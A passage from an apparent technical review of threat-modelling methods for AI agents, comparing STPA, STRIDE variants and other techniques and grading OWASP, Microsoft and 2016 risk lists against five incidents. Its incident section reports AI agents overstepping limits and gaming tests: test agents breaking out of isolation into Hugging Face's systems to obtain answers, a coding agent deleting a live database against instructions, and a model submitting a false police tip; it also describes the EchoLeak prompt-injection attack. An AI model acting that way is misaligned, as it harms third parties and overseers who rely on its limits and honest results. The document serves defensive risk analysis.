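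Koivisto nevertheless judged that the benefits did not justify the extra time. That judgement may not carry over to agents. The cooling system has hand-operated valves, a manually started pump and no automatic control, whereas an AI office assistant that chooses its own commands has many more opportunities for the interactions STPA is meant to expose. Koivisto does not say whether he had read the old model before writing his scenarios. Doing so would have made full recall much easier. The plant's operator, Fortum, supplied the topic and paid for the work, and seems to have had little reason to favour the new method.

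Two older comparisons had mixed results, according to Teikari. At the Darlington plant in Canada, STPA identified more hazards and causes than the existing FMEA, but none of the additions was particularly significant. For the Japanese cargo vehicle, STPA identified every cause in the fault trees and added others, such as delayed commands and delayed feedback. In both cases, STPA came later and could improve on the earlier analysis, and a second FMEA might also have found something new.

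None of these tests randomly assigned comparable analysts to STPA or FMEA, gave them equal time and counted their valid and invalid findings. NRC staff examined six versions of software FMEA and found no sound technical basis for requiring any of them, but that finding does not show whether STPA would do better.

### Google's account

Google's reliability engineers have used STPA on ordinary software, which resembles the office assistant more than a reactor does. Falzone and Treynor Sloss illustrate the method with a 2021 outage. A program at Google reduces the computing quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. It received a usage figure that was far too low for one critical service, and calculated a quota too small for the service to work properly. Google delayed the change for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but nobody was notified. The program then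 applied the new quota and caused a significant outage.

In STPA terms, the program gave a command it should not have given because its feedback was wrong. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that engineers had paid much more attention to how the program calculated quotas than to where its usage figures came from. The same could easily happen with an agent if a team tests the model's decisions thoroughly but not the search results it relies on. However, Falzone and Treynor Sloss published this analysis three years after the outage and do not report that anyone made it beforehand.

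Falzone and Treynor Sloss also report that analyses of Google's most complex systems found hundreds of scenarios before any of them had led to an outage, and that each analysis took some engineer-weeks. One of the presenters of *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, 2026) has applied such methods to dozens of Google's internal systems over five years. Google would probably not have continued for so long if its engineers found the work useless. But Falzone and Treynor Sloss do not say how many scenarios turned out to be wrong or trivial, or how many a less laborious review would have found.

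### The number of scenarios

Suppose a system has 20 control actions. Each can be unsafe in four ways, and each unsafe action can come from any of the four parts of the control loop:

20 control actions × 4 = 80 unsafe actions

80 unsafe actions × 4 = 320 scenarios

At five minutes each, the 320 scenarios would take nearly 27 hours. If the office assistant has six control actions (sending mail, writing a note, and changing or deleting a file or a record), they give 24 unsafe actions and 96 scenarios, almost the same as the 94 candidate threats from STRIDE-per-element.

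These totals are only a rough guide, because some combinations make no sense and others need several scenarios. For example, the assistant might misjudge a deletion because the request was vague, its notes were out of date or it had confused two tables. Koivisto found that the total depended greatly on how far the analyst merged similar causes, so the number of scenarios is a poor measure of how thorough an analysis was.

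STPA also has no built-in way to rank its results. Koivisto considers this a problem for systems already in use, because their owners probably cannot fix everything. He mentions a crude scoring system that other researchers have added. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their hazards because there is too little public data on how often things go wrong. The company with the office assistant could still start with irreversible actions, since this requires no estimate of probability.

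### Differences between analysts

Carlucci and colleagues expect other analysts with the same documents to draw different control structures and find different hazards. They also used language models to suggest and group scenarios, and warn that this may have affected which scenarios they considered. STPA records the link from each scenario to a loss, so a reviewer can at least see where two analyses differ.

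The NRC exercises offer some evidence on how to reduce the variation. Teams of about four or more people gave the most consistent results, although Thomas and colleagues do not report a measure of agreement such as Cohen's kappa. Participants found it important to have an expert facilitator available. NRC staff still listed analysts' competence among their main uncertainties and said they did not understand well what determines the quality of an STPA. The course was introductory, and the report mentions an 80-hour class as more extensive training. A small company building an office assistant is unlikely to have anyone with that training.

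An analyst's skill cannot fully make up for a poor model of the system. Suppose the office assistant's database and its backups are in the same account, and the assistant's credentials can delete both. If the control structure shows the database but not the backups, the analyst will probably assume the company can reverse a deletion. The company could in fact lose both, as PocketOS did. The account's administrators could quickly correct the diagram if the analyst asked them.

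## Threat modelling tested in software security

Researchers in software security have often given one system to many teams and counted the valid and invalid threats on each team's list, which the tests of STPA did not do. Most of the analysts were students. The researchers usually judged validity against a reference list from experts.

### A STRIDE exercise with 57 students

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed 57 final-year master's students over three years as they applied STRIDE-per-element. In the first two years, ten teams with 41 students analysed a system for publishing newspapers online, which had no security controls yet. The students had three lectures and a four-hour lab session, then about ten days to finish at home. Their diagrams averaged 14 elements, because most teams chose to analyse only part of the system.

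For each element, the students consulted "threat trees", 12 published diagrams that break threats such as spoofing into the specific ways they could happen. A team had to report each specific threat only once, even if it affected several data flows.

| Result | Average of ten teams | Team with the most valid threats | Team with the fewest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid threats found | 21.1 | 53 | 8 |
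| Valid threats missed | 38.7 | 2 | 52 |
| Invalid threats listed | 4.9 | 15 | 7 |
| Precision | 81% | 78% | 53% |
| Recall | 36% | 96% | 13% |

One exceptional team raises the average recall considerably. The median team found about 26% of the threats on the experts' list. Teams missed denial-of-service threats the most, overlooking almost three for each one they found.

The teams found 1.8 valid threats per hour of work, or one every 33 minutes, not counting the time they spent writing them up. At that rate, finding 30 valid threats to the office assistant would take nearly 17 hours. The earlier estimate of five minutes per candidate threat may therefore be too low, at least for beginners.

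Teams that spent more hours did not find more valid threats, but teams that rated the search as more difficult did (a correlation of 0.81). Scandariato and colleagues suggest that being aware of the difficulty may lead to better results. Finding more threats could also make the search seem harder, since a team that works through most of the catalogue discovers how long it is. Overall, the students rated the work as easy or of normal difficulty and seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

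In the third year, four teams with 16 students analysed a version with logins and access controls. Their diagrams were much larger, averaging 47 elements, and the work took 74 hours instead of 25. Precision was 76% and recall 31%, so the earlier results were not limited to a system without security features.

These four teams also wrote rules about who could do what in the system before they used STRIDE. All four had training in security, but none of their rules covered deleting information, which was a relevant concern and is the kind of action that emptied the office assistant's customer table. After the STRIDE analysis, the teams wrote more thorough security requirements, such as time limits on login sessions and checks on input, though some improvement would be likely in any second attempt. The study does not report whether they added rules about deletion.

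### Checking elements or interactions

A controlled experiment with 110 students compared STRIDE-per-element with STRIDE-per-interaction. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated the comparison with 45 students and a home-monitoring system. They randomly assigned the students to one of the variants and then to partners, forming 22 teams.

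| Average per team | Original: per element | Original: per interaction | Replication: per element | Replication: per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid threats | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Valid threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |
| Precision | 62% | 58% | 40% | 43% |

The per-element teams did slightly better in the original study and slightly worse in the replication, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Teams in the replication found fewer threats with either variant, probably because they had about two hours instead of four and worked in pairs instead of groups of three to five.

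A non-significant result does not prove that two methods perform equally well, so Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the variants were equivalent. They defined equivalence as a difference of less than half a valid threat per hour and less than five percentage points of precision. They could not establish equivalence either. The teams ranged from no valid threats to nearly 11 per hour, which was too much variation for a sample of 22 to reveal a small difference between the variants.

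The original experiment found a significant difference in recall, but the replication did not count missed threats and so could not check that result. This gap matters to anyone reviewing an agent with access to a live database, since a missed threat usually does more harm than an invalid entry. Sion and colleagues' argument that checking elements one at a time causes analysts to miss threats remains plausible, but the replication neither supports nor weakens it.

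Strict marking also lowered precision in the replication, because a threat without a written description or assumption counted as invalid even if the team had matched it to the right element. One team submitted 70 threats, and 63 were marked invalid. Without that team, the average number of invalid threats in the per-element group falls from 11.3 to 6.5.

### Risk first or risk last

Analysts using STRIDE normally list the threats first, then decide which matter. In a risk-first method, they begin with the system's most valuable assets and ignore threats that do not endanger those assets. This resembles the hazard-based approach, except that analysts still look only for attacks.

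*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared STRIDE-per-element with a risk-first extension called eSTRIDE, using two teams of professionals from the automotive industry. A team of three used STRIDE-per-element, and a team of four used eSTRIDE. Each team had two three-hour sessions to analyse a mobile app that updates the software in a vehicle's control units.

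| Priority of valid threats | STRIDE team | Risk-first team | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Medium | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Low | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 13 | 6 |

The risk-first team found twice as many high-priority threats, including all four that the STRIDE team found. It spent the first session adding assets and assumptions to its diagram, so it did not find the threats sooner. The STRIDE team finished about an hour early.

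The STRIDE team also listed 15 threats that were too vague to assess. One read, "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." The other team described what data an attacker could collect from the phone and how they could use it. Tuma and colleagues left the vague entries out of their calculation, which gave both teams a precision of 100%. Counting them as invalid would have given the STRIDE team a precision of 12/27, or 44%. The vague entry would be of little use to a developer choosing safeguards, much like a score of 1 on the four-step scale.

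Only one team used each method, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the method. The risk-first team had an extra member, a trainee, and relied more on its vehicle systems expert. Tuma and colleagues acknowledge that team dynamics may explain some of the differences in how the two teams worked.

The overlap is informative regardless of the cause. The teams found 19 different valid threats, and only 6 of these (32%) were on both lists. This also allows a rough estimate of what both teams missed, using a method that biologists use to count animals. If the teams had searched independently and every threat had been equally easy to find, the STRIDE team's share of all valid threats would be about the same as its share of the other team's:

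Estimated total = 12 × 13 / 6 = 26

That would leave 7 valid threats that neither team found. Some threats are easier to find than others, which biases the estimate downward, but the risk-first team deliberately skipped some less important parts of the system, which biases it upward. The estimate therefore suggests only that two experienced teams may still miss valid threats.

### Cards, personas and attack trees

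The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, compared STRIDE with two methods that rely more on imagination. Security Cards are a deck of prompts about attackers' motives, resources and methods, and the people an attack could affect. In Persona non Grata, analysts invent attackers and work out what each would do. One example is Mike, a contractor who releases raw sewage into parks and rivers after the local authority turns him down for a job. The persona is based on an attack in Queensland, Australia, in 2000.

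Mead (2018) describes the study in *Adventures in Threat Modeling*. It had more than 250 participants, from beginners to professionals. Each team learned one method and applied it to either a drone or an aircraft maintenance app, then did the same with a second method and the other system. The researchers compared the results with the threat types professionals had identified. The table combines Mead's account with a 2018 summary by the Software Engineering Institute.

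| Method | Teams | Threat types found | Variation between teams | Invalid threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 13 | Many missed | Large | Fairly few |
| Security Cards | 23 | Nearly all, across the teams | Large | Many |
| Persona non Grata | 17 | A limited range | Smallest | Few |

Teams did not report a majority of the valid threats with any of the methods. Teams using Security Cards covered nearly all the threat types only when the researchers combined their lists, so a company with one team should not expect that coverage. Teams using certain methods never listed some types, and adding more teams with the same method might not have helped.

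The institute then designed a hybrid in which a group brainstorms with the cards, describes likely attackers and discards the implausible ones. In its summary, the institute calls the study of this hybrid inconclusive. Combining methods makes sense because they have different gaps, but the benefit may not justify the extra work.

Other experiments compared attack trees with misuse cases. An attack tree starts with an attacker's goal and branches into ways of achieving it, while a misuse case describes how someone could abuse a system function. Scandariato and colleagues summarise an experiment by Opdahl and Sindre in which 63 students tended to list more threats with attack trees. Nobody checked whether those threats were valid, so the longer lists may not have been more useful. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) reports that a later comparison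 in industry also favoured attack trees, but the difference was not significant.

In an experiment with 33 students, misuse cases that showed the system's architecture led to the same number of threats as ordinary misuse cases but to significantly more safeguards. This is some evidence for drawing a diagram of an agent even if it reveals no new threats, because the diagram may show where a safeguard could go.

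Mbaka and Tuma's 2022 paper describes an experiment in which CORAS, a diagram-based method, was better than a text-based method for identifying threats. But a replication found the two methods equivalent in the quality of the threats and safeguards.

*Empirical assessment of the perception of graphical threat model acceptability* (2025) had 38 bachelor's students try attack-defence trees, attack graphs and CORAS, and found attack-defence trees and CORAS broadly acceptable. People are more likely to use a method they find acceptable, but acceptability does not show how well a method finds threats. The students who used STRIDE had few complaints about difficulty, yet most of them missed the majority of the threats.

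### Why an expert list is a weak substitute for later faults

Experts can draw up an answer list in a few days, whereas real faults may take years to emerge. But a team scored against the experts' list does well by thinking of the same threats they did, whether or not those threats lead to real faults.

Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as valid only if it clearly matched an entry in the STRIDE threat trees. A real threat missing from the trees would therefore have been counted as a mistake. Their two experts disagreed on fewer than 4% of the 260 threats they reviewed, which shows that they applied the trees consistently but not that the trees were complete. Mead notes that threats outside the professionals' list could be false positives or "just unusual".

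Experts' assumptions also affect which threats they count as realistic. In a 2024 study, Mbaka and Tuma asked students to separate realistic threats from bogus ones. One threat was that an outsider without a login could put code into a project on GitHub. It was bogus according to the answer key, because GitHub lets owners set rules that protect parts of a project from unwanted changes. But those rules work only if the owners have switched them on. Many incidents happen because an available safeguard was not used, as when a coding agent had access to production data that the provider could have kept separate.

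An answer list also usually gives every threat the same weight. Suppose experts list 20 threats to the office assistant, and five faults come to light over the next year, only two of them on the list. One analyst finds 15 of the listed threats, including those two, and nothing else. A colleague finds only 8, including one of the two, but also predicts the three faults the experts missed. The first analyst scores higher against the list, although the colleague predicted four of the five faults and the first analyst only two.

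| Analyst | Recall against the experts' list | Recall against later faults |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15/20 = 75% | 2/5 = 40% |
| Colleague | 8/20 = 40% | 4/5 = 80% |

An experiment that checked predictions only against the experts' list would rank the wrong analyst higher, and would probably count the colleague's three best predictions as false positives.

Threat models and vulnerability records also describe problems at different levels of detail. Most of the MCP flaws that He and colleagues studied came from poor input validation. An analyst reviewing a design can warn that a file name might contain a command, but cannot know which programmer will forget to check for one. To compare the two fairly, a researcher would have to decide whether a general warning counts as predicting a specific flaw, which is the same problem as separating scores of 1 and 2 when judging a risk list.

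None of the experiments described so far compared a threat model with vulnerabilities found after it was written. Their recall figures are therefore evidence of how well analysts reproduce expert judgement, but only indirect evidence of how well they anticipate faults. To test anticipation directly, researchers would need to archive a threat model with its diagram, wait for faults to emerge, and exclude those in parts of the system added later. People who had not written the model would then match the remaining faults to its entries. The list of faults would still be incomplete, because nobody finds all of them.

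Companies could do this with their own records, but few seem to have a routine for it. For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 practitioners at seven large organisations. Development teams mostly followed up threat modelling results ad hoc. Incident responders rarely attended the sessions, mainly for lack of time, although two interviewees thought the responders' knowledge of real attacks would be particularly useful. Without them, a company can easily fix a fault and never learn whether an old threat model had included it.

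### New York City's cyber defence

A field study came closer to testing threat modelling against real attacks. *The Battle for New York*, by Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, describes how they introduced threat modelling in 2017 at New York City Cyber Command, which protects the city government's networks. The 25 participants made up 37% of its staff, and none had used threat modelling in their work before.

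They learned Center of Gravity, a method from military planning. The analyst states an objective, identifies the asset it most depends on, and lists what that asset needs to work. For each need, the analyst asks what could make it fail and who or what could take advantage of that failure. For the office assistant, the objective might be accurate customer records, the central asset might be the database, and one of the database's needs might be a working backup.

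After a one-hour class, each participant spent an average of 37 minutes applying the method to their own job. Together they proposed 147 measures. They said 33% were new, 31% would improve existing defences and 36% were already in place. Stevens and colleagues then used 120 days of records to see what three of the new measures had achieved.

| Proposal | What the city did | Result |
|---|---|---|
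| A further check when users log in | Introduced it for 80 accounts | It stopped attempts to take over five privileged accounts |
| More monitoring | Put sensors on 1,331 computers and other devices | They detected 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical |
| Testing by outsiders | Invited researchers to attack a web service for 24 hours | 17 researchers took part and found three unknown flaws |

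Two hours of training produced these benefits, which the city's compliance with existing standards had not. But the study had no comparison group. Staff who spent the same two hours on a checklist of good practice might also have proposed an extra login check.

The results are also a weak test of whether participants anticipated incidents, because Stevens and colleagues measured what the new defences caught and did not match each participant's list of threats to later events. Sensors on unmonitored machines will detect intrusions regardless of why they were installed. For the web service, an employee had correctly predicted that automated scanners would overlook complex flaws, but the prediction didn't identify any of the three flaws that the researchers found. Two of the organisation's leaders judged 23 of the 25 threat profiles accurate, but they were rating plausibility, much as the experts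 did in the student experiments.

The study is more encouraging about anticipating failures that involve no attacker. Six participants warned that a typing error in a configuration file could disrupt several systems. The city responded by requiring one person to propose changes to its access rules and another to review and make them. Stevens and colleagues do not report whether this prevented any errors. Seven participants were concerned about physical damage to network equipment, which they thought was most likely to be accidental. People using Center of Gravity look for anything that could stop something from working, which includes accidents as well as attacks.

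### Advice from a language model

Companies can now ask a language model to draft a threat model or check one. Mbaka and Tuma's 2024 study tested the second use in a pilot with 41 master's students. Each student received ten realistic and ten bogus threats about two common software tasks and had to select the realistic ones. Some had a data-flow diagram, some could consult OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, some had both and some had neither.

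| Help available | Realistic threats selected (of 10) | Bogus threats selected (of 10) | Share of selections that were realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 70% |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 63% |
| Language model | 9.4 | 4.7 | 67% |
| Both | 8.1 | 7.4 | 52% |

Students who could consult GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised more of the realistic threats but also accepted more bogus ones. Everyone in the two groups with access to the model took its first answer, and most knew little about security. The diagram did not clearly help. The groups had only about ten students each, and current models are far more capable, so the exact figures don't predict what a company would get today. The tendency to accept the first answer is more likely to persist, since a better model gives people less reason to question it.

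This matters for model-generated lists, such as the threats that Nguyen and colleagues used to compare 16 frameworks. Reviewers of such a list must reject plausible but wrong entries, and the students with a model did worse at that task.

The pilot does not show how well a model can predict vulnerabilities, because the students judged ready-made threats and the researchers had written the answer key. A better test would give a model the design of a real product and compare the threats it lists with vulnerabilities disclosed after its training data ended, since older ones might have been in that data. Researchers should also report the length of the list, because a model can easily produce hundreds of entries, and some could match real vulnerabilities by chance.

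### What carries over to agents

Low recall probably carries over to agents. The students had documentation, training and a fixed system to analyse, and they still missed most of the threats the experts found. A team reviewing an agent may have less experience and a larger system, with tools that change from month to month. It should assume that its first list is incomplete, even if the work seemed easy.

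A simple way to miss fewer threats is to have several people make separate lists. If each analyst independently finds 36% of the valid threats, two will together find 1 − 0.64², or 59%, and three will find 74%. The real gain will be smaller, because people with the same training tend to overlook the same things. Comparing the lists before merging them also lets the team roughly estimate how many threats it has missed without an expert list, as with the two automotive teams.

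Analysts' habits may be a particular problem when modelling threats to agents. In both the 57-student study and the 2022 replication, teams found relatively few threats involving elevation of privilege, the STRIDE category that best fits prompt injection. This is partly because STRIDE-per-element checks for such threats only at processes. Experience may help, since *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (Tuma and Mbaka, 2022) notes that the threats experts find are spread more evenly across the categories than those beginners find.

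The precision figures carry over much less well. Average precision under STRIDE-per-element ranged from 40% to 81% in the student experiments, which differed in their systems, their teams and their rules for marking incomplete entries. A company could better estimate how much time it will waste on invalid risks by checking a sample of its own list.

The experiments also do not identify a best method for agents. Differences between teams using the same method were often larger than the average difference between methods. A team with time to sift through many invalid entries might reasonably start with Security Cards, because they produced the widest range of threats.

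The experiments provide almost no evidence about agents' mistakes, because the answer lists contained only security threats. Mead's institute later had 108 students apply Persona non Grata to a drone, and one heading for rejected entries was "Not a security threat". A prediction that the office assistant would misread a request and empty the customer table might have been rejected for the same reason.

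These studies also do not show how many analysts would discover prompt injection for themselves. The newspaper system, the home monitor and the vehicle app run fixed programs, and none uses a language model that might mistake a customer's email for an instruction. Repeating the 2022 experiment with the office assistant would take fairly little effort, since the original required only 22 small teams and about two hours. The answer list should include mistakes as well as attacks, and the researchers would need to record which students already knew about prompt injection.

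## Five incidents checked against the lists that preceded them

The experiments compared analysts with experts. Published lists can also be compared with real failures, because anyone can look up the lists' wording and dates. This section checks five incidents between June 2025 and July 2026 in detail: an attack that researchers demonstrated on an office assistant, a coding agent's deletion of a live database, a run of flaws and malicious plugins in a popular agent framework, and two failures during AI companies' own tests.

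Each list gets the score of its best entry from before the incident. A score of 0 means nothing fits, 1 means a broad category fits, 2 means the entry describes the mechanism, and 3 means it also describes a safeguard that would have stopped the incident. Doubtful cases get the lower score. The scores are this reference's own and come from a single reading, made with knowledge of how every case ended. The five cases are well known and differ a lot from one another, but they are not a sample of agent incidents, so the share that a list anticipated can't be generalized to other incidents.

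| Incident | Date | OWASP lists in force | Microsoft's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | June 2025 | Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025; first agent threat list | Version 1 |
| Replit deletion | July 2025 | The same two | Version 1 |
| OpenClaw | From January 2026 | Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025; agent threat list 1.1; Top 10 for agents | Version 1 |
| Hugging Face intrusion | July 2026 | The same three | Version 2 |
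| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | The same three | Version 2 |

The 2016 list of accident problems predates all five incidents. OWASP is scored on the best entry from any of its lists, so it has more chances to match an incident than the other two taxonomies.

### EchoLeak, June 2025

EchoLeak, a crafted email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out data, was a demonstration with no known victim. Such an attack can count as the agent's action under Kumar and colleagues' coding rules, even though a user's request set it off, because the rules count a system as acting when it fetches an outside resource without a person choosing that step.

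EchoLeak was probably discovered well before it was published in June, because researchers usually report a flaw to the vendor and wait for a fix before they publish. Microsoft's taxonomy came out in April, so it may have come after the discovery. OWASP's general Top 10, from November 2024, can be judged more safely on whether it anticipated the flaw.

That Top 10 and Microsoft's taxonomy both score 2. Prompt injection is first in the Top 10. The taxonomy lists indirect prompt injection as "cross-domain prompt injection", and Microsoft had already got an email assistant to forward internal mail.

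Neither gets a 3, because it is hard to identify a recommended safeguard that would certainly have worked. Filters catch only the hostile wording they recognise. Human approval helps only at steps that somebody has identified as risky, and Copilot could send the data out while answering an ordinary request. The 2016 list gets a 0, since it covers accidents caused by poor design and has no entry for an attacker's email.

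### The Replit deletion, July 2025

The Replit agent reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing, and no attacker was involved. The closest match, "rogue agents" in OWASP's Top 10 for agents, does not count as anticipating the incident, because OWASP published it almost five months later and used the deletion as the example.

"Excessive agency", in the November 2024 Top 10, does count, and it scores a 3. One of its examples is a tool that deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation, and it advises having a person approve high-impact actions. If software had held the command for approval, the user would presumably have refused it, because the instructions had already ruled out any change, and the database would have survived.

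Microsoft's example of an agent that is told to "get rid of it" and deletes a whole table looks even closer, but that agent misread a vague request, while the Replit agent reportedly had clear instructions. A developer who learned from the example might write more precise requests or make the agent ask what "it" refers to. Neither would have helped at Replit, so the entry gets a 1. Another scorer could fairly give it a 2, since it warns that an agent may delete a table even when nobody is attacking.

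Two entries on the 2016 list, negative side effects and unsafe exploration, fit the incident loosely, and either would score 1. Choosing between them would require knowing why the agent issued the command, which is not clear from the public account.

### OpenClaw, early 2026

OpenClaw appeared in January 2026, weeks after OWASP published its Top 10 for agents. According to Microsoft, the launch led to more than 2,100 agents within 48 hours. An audit soon afterwards found 512 vulnerabilities. In the first week, over 1,800 exposed installations were leaking credentials, including the keys that programs use to log in to other services. Some malicious plugins in OpenClaw's marketplace posed as trading bots and stole credentials.

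People who ran the exposed installations lost control of their credentials. Microsoft does not report how many accounts were later abused or how many people installed a malicious plugin, so it is unclear how much harm resulted.

The flaws and the plugins need separate grades. In their registry, Kumar and colleagues similarly record a disclosed flaw and a later attack campaign separately only if the campaign has its own source and raises its own question about harm.

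The best-known flaw, the one-click CVE-2026-25253, allowed an attacker to hijack a WebSocket, a connection that stays open between a web page and a program. This is a weakness in ordinary software, and exploiting it requires no error by the model. OWASP's "unexpected code execution" describes the result, but it covers unsafe code that the agent itself writes or runs. A developer who followed it would probably have restricted the agent without securing the connection. It gets a 1, as does "agent compromise" in version 1 of Microsoft's taxonomy, which also describes a result.

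OWASP did better on the plugins, earning a 2 because its supply-chain entry covers compromised ones. The usual remedy, verifying where a component came from, would not have been enough here, because a signature only proves who published a plugin, and thieves can sign the plugins they publish. Restricting a plugin's access to credentials is also sound advice, but a trading bot may plausibly need them.

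Microsoft's version 1 gets a 1 for the plugins because its example was an attacker tampering with a legitimate tool. The supply-chain entry in version 2 came too late to count. The 2016 list gets a 0 for both the flaw and the plugins.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, and had reduced their tendency to refuse such work for the test. The test environment was meant to give the models no direct internet access, but they got into Hugging Face's production systems and obtained solutions to the test there. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

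Hugging Face was the main victim. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, with no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI's technical report six weeks later described a more serious breach. According to the summary in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. Separately, OpenAI found that the models had used four accounts on other services during the incident.

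Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. The AI Incident Database dates it to 11 July. Related activity had started in May, before version 2 of Microsoft's taxonomy came out on 4 June. The grade is the same whichever date is used, because everything added in version 2 concerns attackers, and no outsider had manipulated these agents.

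One of the best matches is "reward hacking", from the oldest list (2016), which means that a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. OpenAI's agents were supposed to solve the test problems but tried to get the answers instead. Training may have encouraged this. Axios reports that some models were rewarded in training after using unintended methods, including an agent that copied an answer it was supposed to work out.

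Amodei, Olah and colleagues also suggested safeguards in 2016, including isolating the system from whatever produces its score and planting "trip wires", weaknesses that trigger an immediate shutdown if the system exploits them. OpenAI had isolated its agents, but the isolation failed. We can only guess whether trip wires would have stopped them, so the entry gets a 2. A strict scorer might give it a 1 because reward hacking, read narrowly, refers only to the reward used in training and not to a test score.

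OWASP's entry on misaligned behaviour (T7 on its agent threat list) covers agents that take harmful or prohibited actions to meet an objective. It also deserves a 2. The human confirmation it recommends could hardly have worked once the agents were acting outside the environment OpenAI controlled. Microsoft's closest entry describes an agent that deletes records to make room for new ones. It gets a 1 because it shows that an agent may put its objective above its owner's interests, but not that it might attack another company's systems.

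These grades assume that the model's behaviour was the main cause. Matias and Zhang instead describe the incident as an evaluation that OpenAI conducted with insufficient safeguards. By their account, the best match would be an entry about weak isolation or excessive permissions, and few such entries would score above 1.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police, July 2026

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from Anthropic, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the opening: "I may have information regarding this case." The model then wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although Anthropic noted that the page contained no description.

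No outsider had attacked or tricked the agent. Its task was to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the agent's instructions, which were in effect a short risk list. They prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

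The harm was slight. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was recorded as spam on the website and that nobody forwarded it to the police. The case counts as an incident because a convincing tip could have wasted investigators' time or misled a grieving family. Anthropic says the cases it identified in this and related categories had minimal impact. The police objected to the delay as well as the tip. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that they learned of the tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model submitted it.

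The best match is again from 2016, when Amodei, Olah and colleagues suggested limiting unsafe exploration by having systems try out actions in simulation as far as possible. Using a saved copy of the police page would have prevented the tip. Anthropic's response was similar. Bot Mutiny reports that the company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works.

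That could justify a 3, but the 2016 entry gets a 2. It is about systems that learn by trial and error, and a team running automated test tasks might reasonably have thought it did not apply to them.

The OWASP edition that extends the misinformation entry to wrong actions would have been a better match, but it came out on 3 August, 16 days after the tip. OWASP's "excessive agency" entry also fits, but whoever wrote the test instructions would have had to recognise an ordinary web form as high-impact, and an automated test has no user waiting to approve anything. OWASP and Microsoft each score 1. Microsoft's entry on misinterpreted instructions covers an agent that takes a loosely worded request too far.

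### The grades

| Incident | OWASP | Microsoft | 2016 accident list |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | 2: "prompt injection" describes the attack, but no listed safeguard was sure to stop it | 2: "cross-domain prompt injection", tried on an email assistant, with the same limit | 0: no entry for attacks |
| Replit deletion | 3: "excessive agency" covers unapproved deletion and recommends approval | 1: the agent in "get rid of it" misread a vague request | 1: "negative side effects" is too broad |
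| OpenClaw: one-click flaw | 1: "unexpected code execution" names only the result | 1: "agent compromise" names only the result | 0: no entry for attacks |
| OpenClaw: malicious plugins | 2: "supply chain" covers harmful plugins, but checks on origin would miss many | 1: covers tampering with a legitimate tool | 0: no entry for attacks |
| Hugging Face intrusion | 2: "misaligned behaviour" covers prohibited means to a goal, but confirmation would not have worked | 1: an agent puts its objective first, but only within its owner's system | 2: "reward hacking" describes the motive, but isolation failed |
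| False police tip | 1: "excessive agency" applies only if a form counts as high-impact | 1: "misinterpretation of instructions" is only a loose fit | 2: "unsafe exploration" fits, but was written for systems that learn |

OWASP and Microsoft both cover all six rows if coverage means a score of at least 1. Anticipation requires a score of 2 or 3, and by that standard OWASP anticipates four rows and Microsoft one. The 2016 list covers three rows and anticipates two. Nearly every row has at least one entry that would look like a match in a mapping exercise but would have given a developer little information, so the difference between coverage and anticipation does not depend on an unusual choice of incident.

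The ranking of the lists is much less certain. Giving Microsoft a 2 for the Replit deletion would double its total. Microsoft also had only one document in force at a time, while OWASP had two or three. Microsoft's taxonomy is broad, but several of its weaker scores are for incidents outside the attacks its Red Team specialises in.

In five of the six rows, at least one list scored 2 or more, but a team would have had to read all the lists to benefit. By July 2026, OWASP's three lists had 37 entries, Microsoft's had 34 and the 2016 list had 5, for a total of 76 with a lot of repetition. Nobody could have known in advance that the entry worth acting on for the police tip would be in the 2016 list.

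### What the methods would probably have raised

There is no public STRIDE, MAESTRO or STPA analysis of these systems from before the incidents, so one can only be reconstructed with hindsight. Reconstructions are weaker evidence than a list dated before the incidents, so they are not graded here.

STRIDE is most convincing for OpenClaw's one-click flaw. STRIDE requires an analyst to check each process for spoofing, which here means asking whether the program verifies who is connecting to it. That question leads fairly directly to the hijacked connection, and the OpenClaw study that built scanner rules around STRIDE suggests that flaws at the boundary between a program and whatever connects to it are recognisable. Catching the malicious plugins would have depended on whether the analyst had included the marketplace in the system diagram. MAESTRO would have been more dependable for the plugins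 because its lists include compromised components.

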